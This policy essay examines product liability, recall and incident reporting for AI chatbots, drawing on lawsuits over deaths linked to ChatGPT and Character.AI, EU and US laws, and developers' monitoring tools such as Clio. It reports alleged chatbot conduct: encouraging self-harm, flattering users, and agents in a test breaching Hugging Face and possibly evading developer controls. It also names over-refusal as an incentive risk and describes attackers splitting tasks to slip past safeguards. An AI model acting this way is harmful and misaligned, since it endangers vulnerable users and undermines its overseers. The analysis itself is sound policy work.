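Suppose a toaster company receives three complaints that the lever sticks and the toast catches fire. CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* gives a company 24 hours to report once it has reportable information. If the company is truly uncertain whether the sticking levers amount to a defect, it may first investigate for a reasonable time. CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2018), the regulation that interprets the reporting requirement, normally limits that investigation to ten working days.

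CPSC staff then consider the pattern of the defect, the number of toasters sold and how badly they could injure someone. The company usually agrees to a recall. If it refuses, the commission can hold a hearing and order it to warn the public and to repair the toasters, replace them or refund the price. A company that fails to report risks large civil penalties.

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2008) pointed out that neither the statute nor the regulations set an objective standard for the last two triggers, and that the commission urges companies to report early and often. This works for products such as toasters, but a chatbot with 900 million weekly users would probably attract allegations of serious harm every day, and a regulator could not investigate them all. A duty to report patterns would be more useful. It would cover findings like OpenAI's discovery that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken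 in long conversations, which the company would have had to report within a day instead of choosing when to publish.

It is doubtful whether section 15(b) covers chatbots. The act defines a consumer product as an "article" for use in places such as a home or school. A heater with faulty software is clearly an article, but a chatbot that people reach through a browser may not be. If the CPSC ordered a recall of ChatGPT, it would probably have to defend its jurisdiction in court before it could address the hazard.

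The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, works in a similar way. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its product is dangerous must correct the problem, warn consumers and inform the authorities through an online portal. It must also report, without undue delay, any accident in which the product caused death or serious harm to health. In a recall, it must normally let consumers choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. Safety assessments must consider a product's ability to learn and change, which suits AI. But the regulation's definition of a product refers to an "item" and does not mention software, so it is unclear whether a standalone chatbot is covered, much as in the United States.

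### Recall and rollback

Recalling a toaster is slow because the company has to find the owners and persuade them to act. If it has sold 200,000 and only half the owners respond, 100,000 dangerous toasters remain in kitchens. OpenAI, by contrast, restored the earlier version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, and no user had to do anything. It removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

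A developer can even withdraw a hosted model from one person, which a toaster manufacturer could not do with its product. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended for about three weeks because his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it to plan threats (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)).

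But a company can fix a product by rolling it back without telling users what was wrong with it. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule that took her off her medication in about 25 days, and that she died the day before OpenAI withdrew the model. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and had not answered in court when IBTimes UK reported on it. If another user had been halfway through such a schedule that week, the withdrawal alone would not have warned them about it, whereas a recall notice could have included advice to see a doctor.

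Some claimants want courts to order companies to withdraw AI products. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT reassured him about his symptoms for weeks before a blood clot nearly killed him. According to Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*, his lawsuit could force OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o, delete training data and suspend its consumer health products until independent auditors certify them as safe. Such an order would amount to a recall without a product safety agency, but it would take years if the case went to trial.

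A recall cannot work once a model's weights are public. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model, and 99.9% of them delete it when the developer asks. Any of the remaining 100 copies could be used to spread it again, and the people who want the dangerous version are the least likely to delete it. Since the developer cannot correct mistakes after release, testing before release matters even more for such a model than for a medicine, which a company can at least stop supplying.

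### Defects of manufacture, design and warning

A dangerous product is not necessarily defective. The CPSC's regulation gives the example of a knife, which has to be sharp to be useful. American courts generally require an injured person to show a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from what the maker intended, such as a loose wire in one toaster out of 10,000. Few faults in a hosted chatbot fit this description, because all its users share the same weights. A server running the wrong version might qualify, or a safety filter that crashes for an hour. A claimant could also argue that a reply departs from the intended design whenever it breaks the developer's own guidelines, as GPT-4o's flattery did. But the flattery came from how OpenAI had trained the model, so a court would more naturally treat it as a design defect.

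Under the usual test, a product's design is defective if the maker could reasonably have reduced a foreseeable risk by designing it differently. In two of the cases against OpenAI, the families cite the company's handling of copyright as evidence that it could have done so. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). Wan's parents note that OpenAI's published rules don't let any user override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, while its guidance on medical advice carries less authority.

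These comparisons are good evidence that OpenAI could have imposed stricter limits, but weaker evidence that stricter limits would have been safer. Refusing to print song lyrics hurts nobody, but ending a conversation with a suicidal person might hurt them. If ending such conversations prevented 20 deaths a year and contributed to 5 others, it would still be the better design, but a claimant would need evidence for both numbers.

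A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a risk they could not be expected to know. A line under the chat box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes prepares users for wrong dates and bad arithmetic, but a parent would not learn from it that the safeguards may weaken after several hundred messages. A better warning would be easy to add, but it would do little for somebody already in crisis. American courts are also generally reluctant to accept a warning in place of a safer design that the maker could reasonably have chosen.

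### Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, along with the company's founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Her complaint alleges that the app's characters posed as real people and as a lover, and that her son's mental health declined severely after he began using the app in April 2023, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia also alleges that the company failed to warn users or their parents.

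The defendants denied the claims and asked the court to dismiss them. They argued that the First Amendment protected them and that strict product liability does not apply to the app because software is not a tangible good (Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

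At that stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. The judge therefore did not find that the app was defective or had caused the boy's death, and other courts are free to disagree. The line between the app and its expressions may also be hard to draw. A missing age check clearly belongs to the app. But when a chatbot encourages a child to hurt himself, the words are an expression, while the tendency to produce them comes from how the developer built the model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided these questions.

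Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son, Adam, to take his own life. In CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, his father says ChatGPT mentioned suicide about 1,300 times over seven months, roughly five times as often as Adam did. That count does not distinguish encouragement from offers of help, so a jury would have to read the conversations.

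OpenAI denies responsibility. In a filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. But manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning makes it hard to call such conversations unforeseeable. Because OpenAI published that estimate six months after Adam's death, the court may have to establish what the company knew earlier.

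*Raine* was still pending in 2026. In February, a California court ordered judges to handle it together with eleven other cases, in which people allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or gave information about self-harm (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). In August, the judge took the early step of approving the lawyers who will lead the claimants' side (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several families, announced three new lawsuits in October.

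### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

American courts argue about whether a chatbot is a product, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as one, including software that runs on the developer's computers. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless (Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026)). Compensation can cover medically recognised psychological harm, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

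The directive deals with updates more directly than drug approval does. Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect arose after it had sold the product. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from a failure to supply a necessary safety update. If an update like GPT-4o's injured someone, the developer could not avoid liability by proving that the version it first released was safe. A developer may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. Developers will probably use this defence often, because pre-release tests can miss so much, but it should fail where a known kind of test would have revealed the fault.

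Courts can also help claimants get evidence by ordering a company to disclose what it knows. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order disclosure from outsiders, such as suppliers and safety authorities, and can make a defendant compile documents that do not yet exist. If an AI assistant built on another company's model injured a tenant, the tenant could use the German rules to obtain records that neither the letting agent nor the assistant's maker held.

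Only natural persons can sue under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. The directive requires a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand to compensate people the agent injures but not those whose money it loses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. If the letting agent's assistant paid a fraudulent invoice, the victim would have to rely on a contract or other laws. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a product it sells may be liable.

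The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for putting the directive into national law. Germany published its act on 27 October. Spain was still at an early stage that month, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In September, Italy adopted separate AI rules that let courts presume that an AI system caused the harm and let victims claim directly from the developer's insurer (Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*).

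The old rules will continue to apply to earlier products for about ten years. This matters less for AI than for household appliances, because developers replace their models often. A substantial modification also counts as a new product, but courts will have to decide whether a monthly update is substantial. Britain is further behind, as its Law Commission proposed similar rules for software in October and expects to report in late 2027.

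The European Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. By then, agents had caused harm even in tests before commercial release. The revised product directive fits those incidents poorly because it applies to products that a company has put on the market or into service.

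### Bills in the United States

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Josh Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same liability as other manufacturers (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The bill he outlined is more lenient. It would make companies liable for agents they design recklessly, and users liable for agents they deploy recklessly (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). A toaster company can owe compensation even if it was careful, but recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a risk. Hugging Face might be able to show that OpenAI did this, because OpenAI had received several warnings, but most victims would know far less about what happened inside the developer.

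Edward Graham reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026), that Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced the bill. An earlier bill by Hawley and Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, is closer to ordinary product law. It would define AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

Other proposals combine liability with regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will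 lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain because the White House remains Republican.

States have moved faster. Since January 2026, one California law has barred defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and another has let people sue operators of companion chatbots that break its safety rules. In 2026 California's legislature also considered two bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, that would require more safeguards for children. A federal law overriding state AI laws might cancel some of these measures. Whether it would also stop lawsuits like *Raine* would depend on its wording, because those claims rely mainly on liability law much older than AI.

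### Where liability falls short

Someone who sues over an injury usually has to prove that the product more likely than not caused it. Suppose that, in a large group of people in distress, 100 would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot and 150 die when they use one. The chatbot is responsible for 50 of the 150 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular death is one in three. If statistics were the only evidence, all 150 families would lose. More generally, if r is the number of deaths with the product divided by the number without it, the product's share of the deaths is

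(r − 1) ÷ r

which exceeds one half only when r is greater than 2.

Families in chatbot cases often have better evidence than statistics, because a conversation log records what the chatbot told someone and when. The log may also help the developer, for example if the chatbot repeatedly recommended a crisis line. The EU's presumptions can make causation easier to prove, but they increase the chance that a developer pays for a death it did not cause.

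If bad financial advice from a chatbot costs 10 million people $20 each, the total loss is $200 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer to recover $20. Class actions can combine such claims, and all EU countries must now have a procedure for collective consumer lawsuits, but people still have to notice the loss and trace it to the chatbot. Some harms, such as a general decline in trust in photographs, may have no individual claimant.

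Consumer-product law can cover people who never used the product, as when a bystander sues over an exploding toaster. It is harder to apply when a user commits a crime. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and relatives and estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. A federal case over the deaths can proceed, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In Florida, OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss three suits over a university shooting. It argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The first argument is strongest when a chatbot only repeats what a library would offer, and much weaker if the chatbot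 encouraged the crime. The people Grok undressed in photographs face another obstacle under the EU directive, because humiliation alone is not a medically recognised injury.

Liability works worst for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and its model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected liability is $50 million a year. If money were its only concern, it would not spend $100 million a year on a safeguard that eliminated the risk, even though the safeguard would save society ten times that amount in expected damage.

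Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but insurers also have limited funds. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages for small incidents that could easily have been much worse. If one breach in 100,000 became a $10 trillion catastrophe, the extra damages for each breach would be $100 million, which a large developer could pay. The extra damages would give developers a reason to prevent incidents like the July attack, but a court would have to guess the probability that a breach becomes a catastrophe.

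### Objections about speech and innovation

Developers argue that liability for what a chatbot says is liability for speech. Conway was not persuaded in *Garcia*, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate" why words that a language model strings together are speech (Futurism). That left room for developers to make a better argument later. American courts have also protected publishers. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after using a published guide to pick mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished earlier cases that had treated aeronautical charts as products, comparing the charts to a compass because pilots use them as tools.

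A chatbot resembles the book when it explains a philosopher's views and the chart when it calculates a dose. The EU directive similarly covers AI systems but excludes information such as media content and e-books. Claims about age checks, alerts to parents or safeguards that fail in long conversations raise fewer concerns about speech, because a court can judge them without deciding which ideas a chatbot may express.

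The objection about innovation is partly about cost. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that plaintiffs' lawyers could "extinguish the AI industry", though he also thinks that early victories like Garcia's may come to nothing. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, warns that differing state rules would burden small businesses most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about productivity and how fast businesses adopt AI. Schruers's argument supports a single national standard more than it supports freedom from liability.

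A Green member of the European Parliament replied more bluntly, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The comparison is fair for faults that have no benefit, such as an assistant deleting its user's files, but less fair when the same feature helps some people and harms others. A developer that pays for every death its chatbot contributes to, but earns nothing extra for a death it prevents, has a reason to make it refuse all conversations about suicide. When courts decide whether a design was defective, they can reduce that incentive by counting the people a stricter design would leave without help.

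## How AI is monitored after release today

A lawsuit over a chatbot usually reaches a judge long after the injury. Correcting the fault sooner requires someone to notice the harm, connect it to the chatbot and tell a person who can change the product.

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers an app that answers customers' questions about their medicines. The app runs on a model from a large Californian developer, and the pharmacy rents access to the model from a cloud company. The app tells a woman with epilepsy that she can safely stop her tablets for a week. She stops, has a seizure and dies.

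### Who notices

Unless her husband finds the conversation on her phone, probably nobody will connect the app with her death. Her doctor knows that people with epilepsy have seizures and has no reason to ask about an app. The pharmacy stores the conversation but is unlikely to pick it out from thousands of others. The cloud company also processed the conversation, but the pharmacy expects the company to keep customers' messages private. The model's developer may never have received the conversation.

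*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the information that could expose such a fault into three kinds. Integration and usage data cover which products use a model, in which industries and how heavily. The companies that host models hold most of this data. Application data cover what people do with a particular product, so the pharmacy has them. Impact and incident data cover what happens to people afterwards, and come from sources such as surveys, official statistics and incident reports.

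The three kinds of records are most useful together. Suppose the cloud company knows that 40 pharmacy apps use the model, one pharmacy knows that 2,000 customers asked its app about stopping epilepsy tablets last year, and hospitals know that 30 of those customers came in with a seizure within a month. Someone with access to all these records could compare the 30 with the number expected among similar patients and, if it was too high, warn the other 39 pharmacies.

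The data are more scattered for some products than for others. OpenAI develops ChatGPT's models, hosts them and runs the app, so it holds the first two kinds of data itself. When someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, no company has any record of that use.

### Who must be told

Each law that requires reports has its own definition of a serious incident, and the definitions differ most in how much harm an event must cause to qualify.

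| | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Similar developers, for models developed or operated in New York |
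| Serious incident | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violation of fundamental rights, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The same, without the code's addition | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, or some deception of the developer | Largely the same as in California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
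| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Generally the same ceiling | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
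| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Not in practice | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 |

Beyond incident reports, Article 72 requires a provider to have a plan for collecting data on how its system performs for as long as people use it. But an EU amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, so they will have little practical effect until those dates.

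California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Act resembles SB 53 but exempts universities (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). It also requires a developer to report an incident whenever it reasonably believes one has occurred, even if it is not certain (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*).

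If the woman with epilepsy lived in Lyon and the developer had signed the Code of Practice, the developer would have to report her death within ten days of learning that its model was involved, but it could learn this a year later or never. If she lived in Sacramento, SB 53 would not require a report even if the developer learned of her death the next morning. Neither law currently requires the pharmacy, which has the record of the conversation, to report anything.

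### A threshold set at catastrophe

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers only a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

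The death in Sacramento doesn't meet this definition. A thousand similar deaths in separate conversations wouldn't meet it either, because bad medical advice is not on the list and each death would probably count as its own incident. The bad financial advice in an earlier example, which cost 10 million people $20 each, would also go unreported, as would the images that Grok made of children.

If someone steals the weights of a developer's best model, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report it until the theft has led to an injury or death. The law's whistleblower section defines the same kind of incident more broadly and includes thefts that cause only loss of property.

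It is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether agents would evade its controls, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. A lawyer could still argue that the agents had not deceived anyone or that catastrophic risk had not materially increased. The attack fits more naturally into the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches.

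There is a reasonable case for a high reporting threshold. California's legislature wanted warning of the gravest dangers without burdening smaller companies, and an office that received every complaint about a chatbot could overlook the most serious one. However, a regulator that hears only about catastrophes will learn very little in most years. It will have no practice investigating incidents when a large one occurs, and no record of moderate harms, which make up most of those publicly known.

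The threshold may also be hard to change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, but it is not required to review the definition of a serious incident.

### Who can order a change

The pharmacy could fix its app within an hour by adding a sentence to the system prompt or switching the app off. The model's developer could retrain the model, which would take longer but would help every other pharmacy that uses it. Both could act voluntarily, but it is harder to say what would happen if they refused.

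California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports it receives and can pass them to the governor, the legislature or other agencies, but it can't order a developer to change or withdraw a model under SB 53. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report, but the law sets a fine only for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, even though smaller developers that train a large enough model must also report.

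The public will learn little from the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have, and points out that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation. SB 53 would therefore not protect a firm such as Irregular, which told four developers about breaches in its tests, if it lost a customer for taking such information to the state.

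The European Commission has stronger powers. It can require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall works only for copies the developer still controls.

Press reports give some idea of how companies and governments respond to AI incidents. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 9,705 news articles about AI incidents for responses, and found them in 6,893 of the articles. They sorted the responses using a list of safety measures that MIT researchers had compiled from published frameworks. About 40% of the labels they assigned were ones they had to add to the list, in categories such as restricting a feature, taking legal action, and avoiding or denying the problem.

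The frameworks therefore left out much of what people do once something has gone wrong. But the count covers articles rather than incidents, so a scandal with 50 articles counts 50 times as much as a scandal with one. And despite the paper's title, how often a response appears in the news doesn't show whether it worked.

### How developers search conversations

Developers can look for harm in the conversations they store without waiting for a report. But staff can't read hundreds of millions of conversations, and most users would not want them to. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio, which uses a model to read them instead.

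Clio takes a large sample of conversations with Claude and briefly summarizes each one, with instructions to leave out personal details. It groups similar summaries, gives each group a title and a description, and arranges the groups under broader topics. It discards any group with too few users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information before employees see them. An analyst could learn, without reading any of the conversations, that several thousand people had asked about stopping their medication.

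Clio can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each request looked harmless by itself, but many accounts were sending requests with the same structure.

This kind of analysis began as a way to see what people were asking about, and Anthropic has since made it a regular part of its research. The company has studied how people use Claude at work and for emotional support. Researchers now also use this kind of analysis to measure particular harms. Sharma and colleagues, for example, used similar methods to look for conversations that distorted users' beliefs.

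Discarding small groups of conversations protects users' privacy but can also hide rare faults. Suppose the software samples a million conversations, each from a different user, and discards groups with fewer than 100 users. A fault that affects one conversation in 50,000 would appear about 20 times, too few for the group to be kept. In a sample of 10 million, it would appear about 200 times, which is enough. The developer could also write a detector for that fault, but only if someone already suspected it.

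Such a search covers only the conversations a developer has and is allowed to analyse. Anthropic's first published results from Clio came from its own consumer app, where it is the developer, host and seller, so they would not have covered the pharmacy's customers.

### What threat reports leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish threat reports, which describe people they have caught misusing their models. OpenAI began in February 2024. In its report on the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic said the attackers had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. It also explained how they had split the work into innocent-looking tasks, which helps other developers look for the same trick.

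Threat reports are collections of cases, so readers can't tell from them how common any kind of misuse is. They seldom include the number of accounts the developer investigated and cleared, or an estimate of how many similar operations it missed. If a developer describes ten operations one year and twenty the next, the increase may be due to more misuse or better detection.

The developer also chooses which cases to publish. It has an obvious reason to favor cases where it stopped criminals over those where its product hurt customers, and these reports are mostly about misuse. Some omissions are sensible because, as Stein and colleagues warn, other attackers can learn from information about misuse. A developer could give the sensitive details to governments in confidence and still publish the totals.

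### Whether anyone learns from the findings

Finding a new kind of harm is of little use if the developer doesn't change how it assesses the next model. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks that describe how they manage severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored these on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two of the criteria concern new risks that emerge after release:

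| Developer | Process for finding new risks | Way to feed them back into risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 75% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | 10% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon, NVIDIA, xAI | 10% | 0% |
| Magic, Naver | 0% | 0% |

Meta scored highest because it commits to designing new tests when experts identify new ways a model could cause a catastrophe. But its process starts only when a model can carry out a dangerous scenario from beginning to end, so it might miss a model that makes one step much easier.

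Google DeepMind's 10% is lower than its 50% for monitoring whether existing safeguards still work. According to its framework, monitoring after release may lead it to update its safety measures. The company is therefore better prepared to discover that an existing safeguard has weakened than to discover a danger it had not listed.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are for written promises, and developers may do more or less than they promise. OpenAI's framework scored 10% for feeding new risks back, yet the company added tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance after the GPT-4o episode. Anthropic's framework scored 0% for finding new risks, although the company has published some of the best research on harm in real conversations. But this work is voluntary, and developers can stop it without breaking their frameworks if they have not promised to do it.

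The scoring system gives this kind of learning very little weight. Feeding new risks back makes up half of a category that is worth 10% of the monitoring score. Monitoring is half of the score for treating risks, which is a quarter of the total:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.00625

A developer that improved from 0% to 100% on this item would raise its overall score by about 0.6 percentage points. Researchers have neglected the subject in other ways. Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring and reporting out of their review of open problems to keep its scope manageable.

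Most frameworks provide for repeated testing. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve frameworks address when or how often to evaluate models. For example, Microsoft promises to re-evaluate its most capable models at least every six months to see whether new techniques have made them more capable. These tests mostly measure what an attacker could do with a model, so they would not reveal that a pharmacy's app was giving bad advice.

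SB 53 could discourage developers from making stronger commitments in their frameworks. A large developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million if it breaks its own framework, but writing that it "may consider" a measure commits it to almost nothing. Stelling and colleagues found such language in most frameworks. A regulator could reduce the incentive to write vaguely by setting minimum requirements for every framework.

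### Proposals to repair the chain

Monitoring has four gaps. Privacy limits what anyone can read, outsiders lack usage figures, developers know little about products built on their models, and nobody combines the reports that do exist.

Researchers can reduce the privacy problem by asking people to donate their conversations, as some have done, but somebody in the middle of a crisis is unlikely to volunteer. A regulator could instead ask a developer to search its own records with software like Clio and hand over only the totals. This would protect users better, but the regulator would have to trust the developer's software or pay an independent expert to check it. Stein and colleagues warn that monitoring paid for by industry can be poor when companies have no incentive to do it well.

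The missing figures on use would be cheaper to collect. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments begin by asking for a model's total use, its use by industry and region, the purposes of requests and how often applications give models tools. Britain's statistics office can already require businesses to answer surveys, and a similar power could cover AI companies. Voluntary reporting would bring figures mainly from the companies with the least to hide. Compulsory figures could show competitors where a market is growing, so officials might have to keep some of them confidential. Governments would also need staff who knew what to ask for.

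Incident forms could also collect some of this information. According to IRMI, the report that New York will require contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. California's form requires the same four items. Neither has to include the model's version or the number of people who had used it. A developer could add both in a few minutes, and an official could then tell whether three incidents came from a thousand users or a hundred million.

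For products built on other companies' models, Stein and colleagues propose that AI agents carry identifiers showing which developer is accountable, and that researchers study logs of what agents do. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes official registers of models to support monitoring and coordination between governments and companies. In the pharmacy's case, a register could help an official find the model's developer, but nobody would learn of the death from it. For that, the pharmacy would need a duty to report serious harm to the developer. A small business would need time and legal advice to comply, and might hesitate to send a supplier evidence against itself. None of these measures would cover someone who runs a downloaded model in private.

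Combining reports would help most with harms that are too rare for one company to recognise. Suppose five developers of similar size each expect two coincidental cases of some injury a year, and each records four. A single developer would see four or more by chance about one year in seven, so it would have little reason to worry. Together the five have 20 cases where 10 were expected, which would happen by chance only about once in 290 years. An authority that received all five reports would have good reason to investigate, provided the developers had defined and counted cases in the same way.

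The breaches in Irregular's tests had a shared cause, but the affected developers announced them separately over seven weeks. Under the RAISE Act, New York's new office may pass on reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and California's authorities have a similar power. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. One national report could then replace several state ones, but it would still cover only catastrophes unless Congress chose a broader definition.

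Stein and colleagues suggest a low-cost first step, in which government offices that already catalogue AI risks watch public sources for evidence of harm. These offices would miss the same cases that the incident databases miss. Governments could then try more demanding options, such as collecting reports of AI incidents from industry regulators or appointing an ombudsman to take complaints from the public. Industry regulators would not know about harms outside their fields. An ombudsman would receive many complaints unrelated to any fault in the AI, and somebody would have to sort them.

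A shared authority would also have to decide how much to keep secret. Companies report more freely when they expect confidentiality, but Stein and colleagues point to cases in other industries where commercial interests conflicted with public safety under full confidentiality. The authority could publish the type of harm, the affected version and the remedy, while withholding customers' names and the details of attacks. The pharmacy's other customers would find the version and the remedy most useful.
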